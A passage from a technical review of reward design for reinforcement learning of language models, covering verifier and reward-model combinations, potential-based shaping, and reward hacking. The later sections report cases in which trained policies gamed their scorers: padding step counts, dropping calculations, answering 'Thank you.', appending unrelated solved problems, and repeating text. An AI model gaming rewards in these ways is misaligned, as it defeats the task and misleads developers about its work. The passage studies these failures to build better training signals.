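With α = β = 0.05, rejected answers earn between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. Accepted answers stay ahead as long as α + β is less than 1. HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely. (The published formula multiplies the rewards by this weight, but a factor shared by the whole group would cancel in GRPO's division, so it can only work if applied to the advantages.)

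The width of HERO's bands matters only in groups that contain both correct and failed answers, so the bands don't limit the reward model's influence when every answer fails. If the reward model gave the four failed rollouts in the earlier example scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, HERO would give them rewards of 0.05, 0.025, −0.025 and −0.05, and GRPO would turn these into the same advantages as before, from +1.26 to −1.26.

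Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 problems whose answers a program can easily check:

| Reward | Easily checked test problems | Hard-to-check test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Verifier alone | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |

They also tried the plain weighted sum. With 10%, 50% and 90% of the weight on the verifier, it scored 57.6, 58.7 and 55.9 on the easily checked problems. Giving the verifier 90% of the weight did worse than using the verifier alone. Cancellation would help explain this, since the reward model's 10% would alone determine the training signal in uniform groups. The result could also depend on how the researchers scaled the reward model's scores.

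Ranking the rejected answers helped more than ranking the accepted ones. One likely reason is that the verifier rejects many correct answers. On a set of problems chosen to be hard to check, three rule-based verifiers recognised only 10% to 68% of the correct answers. When the verifier rejects every answer in a group, the reward model can still score the correct ones higher. But when a group has both accepted and rejected answers, HERO's bands keep a wrongly rejected answer below every accepted one, so HERO's guarantee depends on the verifier's accuracy.

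When the researchers trained on problems that the verifier handles badly, HERO scored 56.8 on the easily checked tests, compared with 55.1 using the reward model alone and 47.4 using the verifier alone. Most of HERO's improvement over the verifier on these tests came from using a reward model. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with one about ten times larger made little difference.

### Starting dense and ending sparse

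Developers can also use the two signals at different times. This worked most clearly in Sun and colleagues' puzzle experiment, where partial credit made successes just common enough for the model to then learn from a pass-or-fail reward. The same switch made no difference in Li and colleagues' programming experiment, where successes were already common.

SCOPE-RL needs an earlier stage because its gate gives no signal until the policy succeeds. If fewer than half of the rollouts on a problem are right, the first stage replaces the problem with a version that lists sub-questions leading up to it. A teacher model writes the sub-questions in advance, and the policy never sees their answers. With m sub-questions, the reward is

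$$R=\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{number right before the first mistake}}{m}+\frac{1}{2}\cdot[\text{everything right}]$$

With four sub-questions, a rollout that gets the first three right and then fails earns 0.375, while one that misses the first earns nothing, even if its final answer is right. This stage therefore gives a signal when every rollout fails, but it can reward a wrong final answer more than a right one.

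| Training of an 8-billion-parameter model | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check alone | 55.8% | 6,936 |
| First stage only | 65.9% | 6,948 |
| Both stages in order | 66.4% | 5,815 |
| Both rewards mixed from the start | 61.0% | 6,518 |

The order made a difference of more than five points. But nearly all the gain in accuracy came from the sub-questions, which also gave the policy a teacher's breakdown of each hard problem. The second stage mainly shortened the solutions.

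A gradual change is harder to arrange than a switch. If a developer slowly lowers the step score's weight, a, in the weighted sum under GRPO, the score's effect fades in mixed groups but stays at full strength in uniform ones until a reaches zero, when it disappears. To fade the effect in both kinds of group, the developer has to apply the weight after normalising. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* applies its weight this way, but to gradually increase the influence of its denser reward.

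### Exploring with one reward and training on another

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, use dense rewards only to find good rollouts. Their method repeats this cycle:

1. Copy the current policy and train the copy for three updates on dense rewards.
2. Let the copy attempt a batch of tasks, and store its rollouts with their outcome rewards in place of the dense ones.
3. Return to the original policy and train it for three updates on outcome rewards alone. Seven-eighths of the data comes from its own rollouts and one-eighth from the stored ones, with the most successful first.
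4. Discard the copy and the stored rollouts, and start again.

The final policy never receives dense rewards, so training doesn't directly push it to earn them. But the stored rollouts come from a different policy, so the algorithm has to correct for how likely the current policy would have been to produce them.

The researchers tested this on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Their dense reward model scores each step and learns from final rewards, much like the conversion that Jia and colleagues analysed. These are success rates averaged over three seeds:

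| Model and algorithm | ALFWorld, without → with RSPO | WebShop, without → with RSPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 69.0% → 74.7% | 65.1% → 70.6% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, PPO | 68.0% → 76.6% | 57.3% → 69.3% |
| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 78.4% → 80.2% | 68.5% → 75.0% |
| 7 billion parameters, PPO | 80.7% → 83.1% | 70.6% → 74.0% |

The comparison counts only the updates to the final policy. RSPO generates about 2.3 times as many rollouts as ordinary GRPO when the copy's training and the stored batch are included. Liu and colleagues ran a fairer test by training the copy on outcome rewards and leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. With the smaller model on WebShop, this version reached 64.1%, no better than GRPO, while the version with dense rewards reached 70.6%. This suggests that the dense rewards themselves helped, although each figure has a standard deviation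 of more than four points.

Training on the dense reward alone made the success rate rise and then fall, even as the dense reward kept rising. The copy must therefore not train for too long. With five or ten updates per cycle instead of three, RSPO did no better than GRPO. At the highest level of dense-reward noise tested, RSPO's success rate was 60.9%, slightly below GRPO's 61.7%, although the researchers describe the method as robust to such noise.

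### Which schemes keep right answers ahead?

The table assumes step scores between 0 and 1 and GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation.

| Scheme | Does a right answer always outrank a wrong one? | Is there a signal when every rollout fails? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, a below 0.5 | Yes | Yes, at full strength whatever the weight |
| Weighted sum, a above 0.5 | No | Yes, at full strength whatever the weight |
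| Centred step credit added to the advantage | On average over a rollout, but not for every token | Yes, between steps of the same rollout |
| Separate normalisation (GDPO) | No | Yes, in proportion to the weight |
| Process score compared among right answers (PAPO) | In groups of eight, but not in much larger ones | No |
| Correctness gating | Yes, except for ties at zero | No |
| Bands (HERO) | Yes, if the bands don't overlap | Yes, at full strength |
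| Dense first, then pass-or-fail | Only after the switch | Only before the switch |
| Dense exploration (RSPO) | Yes | Only if the copy finds a success |

HERO and the weighted sum with a small a are the only schemes here that fully satisfy both conditions. But scoring right answers above wrong ones offers no protection in a group with no right answers, and nearly every group on the hardest prompts has none. A developer who wants the step scores to have only a small effect in those groups has to apply the weight after the division or remove the division. Neither method guarantees that following the step scores will eventually lead to a right answer. Potential-based shaping, a way of designing the added reward, can at least guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

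## When does an added reward leave the objective unchanged?

Suppose a score measures how promising the current situation is, and the learner earns the change in that score at every step. Adding this reward leaves the best policy the same, provided that the score is zero when the rollout ends. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, introduced the method, which is known as *potential-based shaping*. The added reward for a step from state s to state s′ is

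$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The *potential* Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, which is at most 1. GRPO doesn't discount, which amounts to γ = 1, so the added reward is the change in potential.

### Why a checkpoint bonus can reward circling

Suppose an agent can make up to ten moves. It starts one move from a checkpoint, which is one move from the goal. Reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the rollout. To encourage progress, the developer adds a bonus of 0.3 for each arrival at the checkpoint. A potential-based version of the bonus instead gives the checkpoint a potential of 0.3 and every other position a potential of 0.

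| Route | Task reward | Total with plain bonus | Total with potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal through the checkpoint | 1 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Back and forth until the moves run out | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Back and forth, then the goal on the last move | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |

With the plain bonus, an agent that never reaches the goal earns more reward than one that goes straight there. Potential-based shaping removes this incentive because leaving the checkpoint subtracts the 0.3 that arriving there added. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) state the general rule that, without discounting, the added rewards around any loop must sum to zero.

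This problem has occurred in practice. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi et al., 2020) describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal instead rode in a loop, repeatedly collecting the shaping reward.

For a rollout of N steps, the added rewards sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

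Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the final potential is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the policy does not affect the starting state. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's average reward by the same amount, so it does not change which policy is best.

Ng and colleagues also prove a converse. Without further knowledge of the task, any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive constant, can make a worse policy the best one in some task. Giving the checkpoint bonus only once would stop the circling, but Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that a one-time bonus can still change which route is preferable. If a route through the checkpoint succeeds 60% of the time and a route around it succeeds 80%, a one-time bonus of 0.3 raises the worse route's expected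 reward to 0.9, above the better route's 0.8.

The potential doesn't have to be accurate. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) use this to learn a potential from a small model's comparisons of images of robot tasks. They argue that wrong comparisons reduce the gain in learning speed but don't risk making the final policy worse.

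### The conditions

The potential must be zero wherever a rollout stops. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) illustrates this with a choice between two end states. The first earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000, while the second earns 100 and has a potential of 10. Without discounting, and starting from a potential of zero, the shaped reward is 1,000 for the first and 110 for the second. Setting both final potentials to zero restores the correct rewards of 0 and 100.

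A time limit also ends a rollout. If the agent in the checkpoint example had nine moves instead of ten, going back and forth would leave it at the checkpoint with an extra 0.3. The checkpoint's potential therefore has to be zero when the rollout ends, although it can be 0.3 earlier.

The requirement that every finished solution have the same potential is easy to miss when a judge model supplies the potential. Suppose the judge scores the working after each line and the developer rewards the change in score. If the developer keeps the judge's score for the finished solution, the total reward is the answer reward plus that final score, minus the score at the start. The objective then includes the judge's assessment of the whole solution, even though each step is rewarded only for the change in score.

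Subtracting the potential at the end can make the reward for the last step negative, even when that step reaches the goal. Müller and Kudenko keep the potential below 0.9 in tasks where the goal gives a reward of 1, so that the step into the goal still has a positive reward.

The shaping term must also use the learner's discount factor. If the learner doesn't discount but the developer sets γ = 0.99 in F, each intermediate state subtracts 1% of its potential from the total reward. Over 1,000 tokens with an average potential of 0.5, the penalty totals about 5, which is much larger than an answer reward of 1.

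Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, show that the potential can change during training and still cancel out of the total reward if the algorithm records each state's potential when the learner visits it. Suppose a line of working has a potential of 0.4 when the policy writes it, and an update then raises this to 0.6. The next step must still subtract 0.4, because subtracting 0.6 would leave an extra penalty of 0.2 in the total.

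Recent papers disagree about whether the guarantee covers a changing potential. Müller and Kudenko update their potential throughout training, citing Devlin and Kudenko's proof. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn that the usual guarantee doesn't apply directly if the potential changes along with the policy, and they recommend freezing it. For GRPO, it should be enough to freeze the potential while scoring each batch. Every rollout for a prompt then has the same offset, which can differ between batches without affecting comparisons within a group.

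The guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same is harder to establish when the potential depends on the action as well as the state. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues proposed learning such a potential from any reward an adviser might give, and claimed that the guarantee still held. Behboudian and colleagues found a flaw in the proof. The shaping lowers the estimated value of each action by a different amount, so it can change which action looks best. On a four-square grid, with advice that pointed away from the goal, the agent failed to learn the best route. A corrected version learned it, but with good advice it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice.

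### What shaping does to a language model's updates

For a language model, the starting state is the prompt. Without discounting, the rewards added by potential-based shaping sum to −Φ(prompt), whatever the model writes. If GRPO gives each rollout one advantage based on its total reward, the shaping has no effect, because subtracting the group's mean removes this constant.

Shaping does affect the updates if the algorithm gives each step the sum of all the rewards from that step onward. Let G<sub>t</sub> be the task reward still to come from state s<sub>t</sub>. With shaping, the sum becomes

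$$G_t+\sum_{k=t}^{N-1}\left[\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\right]=G_t-\Phi(s_t)$$

Potential-based shaping is the same as using Φ(s<sub>t</sub>) as a baseline, so it doesn't change the average update but does affect the noise. Suppose a policy succeeds 75% of the time from some point. Without a baseline, the next step has a weight in the update of 1 after a success and 0 after a failure. With a potential of 0.75, the weights become +0.25 and −0.75, and the average squared weight falls from 0.75 to about 0.19. A badly chosen potential can increase the noise. With a potential of −2, the weights would be 3 and 2, and the average squared weight would be 7.75.

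Rollout B of the algebra problem, which drops a sign in its last line, shows that the effect of an added reward depends heavily on how the algorithm sums rewards. Suppose the potential is the policy's chance of success, which is 0.25 at the prompt and 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.75 after the four correct lines. The final potential is zero.

| Credit for rollout B | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Line 4 | Line 5 |
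|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All shaped rewards from this line onward | −0.25 | −0.40 | −0.50 | −0.60 | −0.75 |
| This line's shaped reward only | +0.15 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.15 | −0.75 |

Summing all the later rewards penalises B's good lines. This doesn't bias training, because successful rollouts that include the same lines give those lines positive credit. For instance, line 4 gets +0.40 in a rollout that ends correctly and −0.60 in one that doesn't.

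Crediting each line only with its own reward, as VinePPO does with steps, looks more useful. The average update is still correct in this example because the potential equals the policy's true chance of success. With any other potential, this method can push the policy in a different direction, and the theorem of Ng and colleagues doesn't rule that out because it is about the total reward.

Potential-based shaping, which is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, can help policy-gradient training only by reducing noise or by making credit based on near-term rewards more informative. It doesn't solve the exploration problem. If each step is credited with the full return, the average update stays close to zero when the policy almost never succeeds. Credit based on near-term rewards could produce a useful update, but only if the potential already identifies good steps.

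Shaping helps more in older algorithms that learn estimates of each action's value and choose actions by comparing them. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that shaping with a fixed potential leads to the same updates as using that potential for the initial estimates. A good potential therefore guides the learner before it has found any reward. This helps explain the large reductions in learning time that Ng and colleagues reported. GRPO keeps no such estimates, so it can't benefit in this way.

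Normalising the rewards can also undo the guarantee. The step-reward version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* subtracts the mean of all the step rewards in a group from each one, then adds up the results. Suppose a group has two failed rollouts, one with five lines and one with ten, and the prompt has a potential of 0.25. The shaping rewards in each rollout sum to −0.25, so the mean over the fifteen lines is about −0.033. Subtracting this mean adds about 0.033 per line, which brings the total to −0.083 for the short rollout and +0.083 for the long one. The algorithm now favours the longer failure, although the two rollouts had equal totals before normalisation.

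### Why advantages work and Q-values can mislead

In addition to their theorem about learning from total rewards, Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of any policy is a valid step reward. Let μ be some policy, good or bad. Its value V<sup>μ</sup>(s) is the average reward it would go on to earn from state s. Its Q-function, Q<sup>μ</sup>(s, a), is the average reward from taking action a in that state and following μ afterwards. The advantage is the difference between them. If the action earns a reward r and leads to s′, then

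$$A^\mu(s,a)=Q^\mu(s,a)-V^\mu(s)=r+V^\mu(s')-V^\mu(s)$$

This is the task reward plus potential-based shaping, with V<sup>μ</sup> as the potential. (If the next state is random, the second equality holds on average.) The value is zero at the end, when no reward remains, so the advantages in a rollout sum to R − V<sup>μ</sup>(s₀). A learner that maximises this sum also maximises the task reward R, even if μ is a bad policy.

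Jia and colleagues also show that the Q-function lacks this property. Their example can be viewed as choosing a method and then choosing how to finish, with a reward only for the finish. With method 1, a careful finish earns 1 and a careless one earns 0. With method 2, a careful finish earns 2/3 and a careless one earns 1/2. Suppose μ chooses method 1 and always finishes carelessly. It earns nothing, so V<sup>μ</sup>(s₀) = 0. The Q-values of methods 1 and 2 are 0 and 1/2, the rewards μ would earn after choosing each one.

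| Choices | Task reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1, careful | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Method 1, careless | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Method 2, careful | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| Method 2, careless | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

A learner that maximises the sum of Q-values chooses method 2 and earns 2/3 instead of 1. The sum counts method 2's expected reward twice, once when the learner chooses the method and again when it finishes. Advantages subtract the reward already expected under μ before each choice, so their sum counts each improvement once.

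The soft scores in *Math-Shepherd* are estimates of Q-values. Summing them over a rollout would reward a policy for taking more steps in promising positions. If a step keeps the chance of success at 0.75, splitting it in two earns another 0.75 without making the answer any more likely to be right. The algorithm avoids this problem if, instead of summing the scores, it credits each step only with its own Q-value and compares it with other possible steps from the same position. It is then in effect using advantages.

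*Rewarding Progress* measures the progress made at each step as the advantage of a separate prover μ. If each step's credit also included all later progress, the same cancellation would leave R − V<sup>μ</sup>(s), and the prover would only supply a baseline. Setlur and colleagues credit each step with only its own progress, so the choice of prover changes the average update.

In practice, advantages have to be estimated, and errors in the estimates can lower the task reward. Jia and colleagues derive a bound on this loss that grows in proportion to the number of steps, for a given estimation error and data coverage.

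### Common step rewards that change the objective

To check whether a step reward is potential-based, we can compare two rollouts that start from the same prompt and earn the same outcome reward. Without discounting, potential-based rewards add the same total to both. Most common step rewards fail this test:

| Added reward | What can change the total when the outcome reward is the same |
|---|---|
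| Average step score | The share of lines that score well |
| Bonus per correct step | The number of correct lines |
| Format reward | The layout of the response |
| Length penalty | The number of tokens |

A bonus of 0.1 per correct line adds 0.5 to a correct five-line solution and 1.0 to the same solution spread over ten lines. Rewarding the fraction of correct lines instead removes this automatic increase with length, but padding can still raise the reward. A solution with four correct lines out of five scores 0.8, and adding five trivially correct lines would raise that to 0.9.

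Even a scheme that always scores right answers above wrong ones can favour a policy that is right less often. Suppose trying small numbers solves a problem 80% of the time with an average step score of 0.3, while setting up an equation solves it 60% of the time with an average step score of 0.9. With a weight of 0.6 on correctness and 0.4 on the step score, every right answer earns more than every wrong one. But the average reward is 0.60 for trying numbers and 0.72 for the equation, so training favours the less accurate method. It does so whenever the step score's weight is above 0.25 and correctness has the remaining weight.

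These rewards aren't always harmful. If a policy can solve every problem and put every answer in a box, a small format reward won't make it prefer wrong answers. But there is no general guarantee that such rewards are harmless, so a developer has to rely on facts about the particular task.

A developer can convert a bonus for correct steps into potential-based shaping by setting the potential to 0.1 times the number of correct lines so far, and to zero at the end. Rollout B would then earn 0.1 for each of its four good lines and lose 0.4 on the last one, for a total of zero. Under GRPO with a single advantage per rollout, the converted bonus would therefore have no effect, so it couldn't rank B above C when both fail. A plain bonus can, but only by rewarding the policy for something other than the right answer.

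A developer who wants to save tokens needs to change the objective with a length penalty. Zhang and colleagues contrast this penalty, which trains a model to trade accuracy for shorter answers, with a potential based on the predicted number of remaining tokens. The potential would reward tokens that bring the response closer to its end, but it wouldn't make short answers worth more overall because every rollout for a prompt gets the same offset. They haven't tested the potential in reinforcement learning.

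## How do step rewards pull a model away from its objective?

An added reward that isn't potential-based can make a model worse at its task while the measured reward goes up. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated rider to balance and then to reach a goal. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024) puts that goal 1,000 metres from the start. The early reward had no penalty for riding away from the goal, so the rider went in circles, as described earlier. On a circle 50 metres across, each lap includes about 50 metres of progress toward the goal. Twenty laps would therefore earn about as much as riding all the way to the goal, and the rider could keep circling to earn more.

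*Reward hacking* means earning a high measured reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. In language-model training, a model can do this by changing the number of steps, avoiding risky steps, writing whatever the scorer rates highly, or giving up the right answer for steps that look good.

### Why training harder on a proxy can lower the true score

A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. Suppose training maximises a proxy R but penalises drift from the starting policy π₀. The best policy under that trade-off gives each response y a probability of

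$$\pi_\beta(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta R(y)}$$

where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Only the proxy score decides which responses become more likely.

Suppose 70% of a model's responses are wrong and score 0.3, and 29.9% are right and score 0.8. The remaining 0.1% don't solve the problem but happen to score 1.

| β | Average proxy score | Right answers | Responses that exploit the scorer |
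|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 0.45 | 29.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.80 | 96.1% | 2.4% |
| 30 | 0.91 | 42.6% | 57.4% |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.3% | 98.7% |

The proxy score rises throughout the table, while accuracy rises and then collapses. Accuracy improves at first because the easiest way to score better is to answer correctly more often. The scorer is also very accurate on the starting model's responses. A developer who checked 200 of them would have an 82% chance of seeing no exploit.

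Learned reward models can pull a policy away from its objective because training changes the text they have to score. Pan and colleagues point out that the policy moves further and further from the reward model's training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate. They add that its scores can vary substantially when only the wording changes.

Step rewards give a policy more ways to exploit scoring errors. The scorer rates every step, often without access to later steps, and the policy usually determines where each step ends.

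### Changing the number of steps

*SPARK* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), introduced earlier as *ScalePRM*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on maths problems without using the correct answers. A 14-billion-parameter reward model judged each step and then the whole solution. One of its rewards weighted the share of steps judged correct at 40% and the overall verdict at 60%. During training, the reward and the average number of steps rose together. For example, the policy solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps after 80 training steps, and in 39 steps after 270. Both solutions reached the correct answer of 70, but the longer one used separate steps for remarks such as that 17 in base b is a number in base b.

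If the judge marks one of 19 steps as wrong, adding 20 harmless steps raises the reward by only 0.011. But GRPO can magnify even this small increase when every verdict in the group is the same.

Rahman and colleagues also tried *selective advantage*, which uses the verdict to compute an advantage for the whole rollout and then removes it from steps whose labels disagree with the verdict. Correct steps in a failed solution get no penalty, and incorrect steps in a successful one get no credit. The policy again wrote more and more steps. The judge found few errors in these long solutions, so the method had little to correct.

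One step reward made the policy put its whole solution in a single step. This reward divided each step's score of +1 or −1 by the number of steps, then credited each step with its own share plus the shares of all later steps. In a correct five-step solution, the steps get credits of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 before normalisation, for an average of 0.6. If the policy labels the same text as one step, all of it gets a credit of 1.

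Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with the choice of baseline in *Stop Summation*, the paper that introduced PURE. They first subtracted the average step reward of the other rollouts from each step's reward. Suppose that average is 0.1 and two solutions each have step rewards totalling 0.6. The subtraction leaves 0.4 for a two-step solution and 0 for a six-step one. Their software started a new step at every blank line, so the policy reduced its step count by no longer writing blank lines. In one example, it wrote a long solution to a triangle problem as a single step and got √545 instead of the correct answer, 30.

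Cheng and colleagues fixed this by applying the baseline to tokens and dividing by the maximum response length, which is the same for every rollout. Rahman and colleagues used step penalties but don't give a formula. A step penalty has to be strong enough to stop padding from raising the total reward, without discouraging steps that a hard problem needs. The right strength will differ between problems.

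### Avoiding risky steps

Cheng and colleagues found that when they trained a policy on the sum of its step rewards, it learned to write plans and leave out the calculations, which are harder to get right. When asked to compute a sum of trigonometric terms, it wrote seven steps, each with its own heading, on which identities to use, and never substituted a number.

Their scorer wasn't unusually bad. They trained it on the human labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected, and it was slightly better at finding the first mistake in a solution than the best process reward model in an earlier comparison. Cheng and colleagues blame the way the algorithm added up its scores. They illustrate this with a failed attempt to rotate a complex number, in which the first three steps are planning and the other six are working:

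| Step | Step score | Credit when summed | Credit under the minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, planning | +0.97 | +2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2, planning | +0.75 | +1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3, planning | +0.99 | +0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4, working | +0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5, working | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6, working | +0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7, working | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8, working | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
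| 9, working | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

Summing the step rewards credits each step with its own score plus all later scores. Although the solution is wrong, the update makes the planning much more likely and all of the working less likely, including the correct fourth step.

Under the *minimum rule*, a solution's value is the score of its weakest step, which here is step 7. Every step up to that point gets −0.70, and the later ones get nothing. The rule also stops a solution from gaining value just by having more steps. Ten steps that score 0.9 each give a total of 9 when summed, but only 0.9 under the minimum rule.

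To apply the rule without rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues replace each step score r<sub>i</sub> with

$$r_i^*=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\,r_i$$

and then sum as usual. The weights favour low scores, and as T approaches zero only the lowest score counts. At T = 0.1, the setting they used for training, steps 1 to 5 in the example get about −0.66, steps 6 and 7 get −0.58, and the last two get almost nothing.

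With summed rewards, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average benchmark score had fallen to about 30, below the model's score of 39.5 before training. Adding an answer check for a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse. With the minimum rule, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps.

However, the minimum rule gives up much of the precise credit assignment that step rewards are meant to provide. In the example, it penalises four good opening steps as heavily as the worst mistake, much as a failed answer check would. It also gives a correct solution a low reward if even one step is wrongly scored low.

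Scoring a solution by its lowest-scoring step still rewards stopping early. If the policy had stopped after the three planning steps, it would have earned 0.75, their lowest score, instead of −0.70. Shorter answers also have fewer chances to include a weak step. If each step independently has a 10% chance of a low score, a ten-step solution has a 35% chance of avoiding one, compared with 90% for a one-step solution.

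### Pleasing the scorer

When Cheng and colleagues used the minimum rule and no answer check, the policy eventually stopped attempting the problems. At about step 270 of one run, the process reward rose while accuracy on the training problems fell sharply. The policy was writing responses such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday.", or nothing. This happened in every run that relied on the process reward alone.

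The scorer scores each step from the problem and the text so far, so the score doesn't reflect whether anything follows. "Thank you." contains no mathematical mistake and could be a harmless opening to a full solution. Cheng and colleagues suggest a generative reward model, which writes out its assessment and could evaluate a step's role in the whole response.

Rahman and colleagues used reward models of this kind, and their policy learned another exploit, which was to attempt the problem and then add an unrelated one that it could solve. For example, one problem was to find how many minutes a walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop. The correct answer is 204, but the policy answered 2.5, a walking speed it had calculated as an intermediate step. It then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −1/2, and the reward model gave the response the maximum score.

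The experiment compared three versions of the reward model. One gave only a verdict, one judged each step of the solution first, and one also explained each judgement. The policy learned to get full marks from the two step-judging versions within 50 to 100 training steps, and from the verdict-only version at about step 400. In all three cases, test accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems fell to nearly zero. Judging the solution's steps therefore didn't make the reward model harder to exploit.

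The remedy was to give a response no reward unless it had exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with no text after the answer. This stopped the policy from adding solved problems, but format rules block only the exploits their designer has thought of. For instance, the policy could still inflate the number of steps without breaking the format rules.

A more general remedy, which Cheng and colleagues recommend for future work, is to retrain the reward model on the policy's latest responses, much as PRIME does. But someone still has to label the new responses correctly, and the policy can change quickly between rounds of retraining.

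### Trading the result for good-looking steps

Even a perfectly accurate scorer can lead a policy away from right answers if the reward also depends on something else. For instance, Clay and colleagues' model seems to have earned nearly all the partial credit for its competition problem without ever giving the correct answer, 117.

The usual remedy is to include the final result in the reward. Cheng and colleagues gave correct answers for about 800 of their 8,000 training problems and used process rewards throughout. These are average scores on five maths benchmarks, using the minimum rule for the process rewards:

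| Starting model | Before training | Answer check only | Process reward only | Process reward and 10% answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Combining process rewards with answer checks did best for all three models, and a small number of checks was enough to prevent the "Thank you" failure in the main runs. The process-only scores look good because they come from the best version of each model, saved before the failure.

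Nearly all of the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where the model trained with both rewards scored 82.5% and the models trained with only one scored 60%. On the other four benchmarks, the three trained versions average between 45.3 and 46.0. The gains for Qwen2.5-7B are spread more evenly, so they are better evidence that combining the rewards helps.

Rewarding the final result as well doesn't keep a model on its objective if the step reward still has too much weight. Singh and colleagues lost accuracy when they weighted Monte-Carlo step credit very heavily. Even the modest step weight in *SPARK*'s 40/60 reward caused trouble, and that reward did worst of the four schemes Rahman and colleagues compared.

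The other three schemes did better. Their average scores on three maths benchmarks were 41.1% with only the reward model's verdict, 41.2% with a 20% weight on step credit added, and 44.0% with selective advantage, presumably including the step penalties. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so a three-point difference could easily be noise. The small gains suggest that the policy learned most of what it could from the verdict. The reward model evaluates every step before giving its verdict, so the verdict may already reflect the quality of the steps.

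### Policies exploit final verdicts too

Outcome rewards are also imperfect, so it would be unfair to compare these failures with a perfect one. A program can pass a weak set of tests by handling only the tested inputs, and a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, as in the face-mask problem. Rahman and colleagues' policy also exploited an outcome reward when it added solved problems to its responses, since its only reward was the reward model's final verdict.

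Another experiment used an outcome reward with no separate judge. The policy wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and each solution received a reward if its answer matched the most common one. At first, this worked about as well as checking against the correct answers. After 150 training steps, accuracy collapsed because the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Rewarding the policy for being confident in its answers failed in much the same way.

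Checking against a known answer is harder to exploit, but it can also fail. In one run, Cheng and colleagues combined answer checks with process rewards at twice the usual strength, and training collapsed at step 365. The stronger process reward might have contributed, but they trace the collapse to the answer check, which began accepting long, highly repetitive responses at step 361 because their final answers were correct. The process reward model also missed the repetition because its training data contained nothing like it.

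The researchers then tried giving no reward to correct responses that repeated themselves. This did little to prevent the collapse, because their detector looked for matching strings of text and the policy repeated the same content in different words. The original failure took only five updates, and they saved a copy of the model every 50 training steps, so checking the saved copies could have missed the start of the problem.

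A developer is therefore choosing between two imperfect signals, and checking the final answer doesn't always produce the better model. With the format rules in place, a policy trained with the best reward model in *SPARK* averaged 47.4% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one rewarded for correct answers. That reward model explained its judgement of every step, then gave a single verdict on the whole solution. The result supports judging the working carefully, but it doesn't show that rewarding each step is better than giving one reward at the end.

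Combining an answer check with a process reward model helps most when the two make different mistakes. The answer check rejects a response like "Thank you.", and the process reward model can give a low score to bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number. Neither caught repetitive text, so combining them didn't prevent the model from collapsing into it.

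## Do step rewards beat outcome-only training once their cost is counted?

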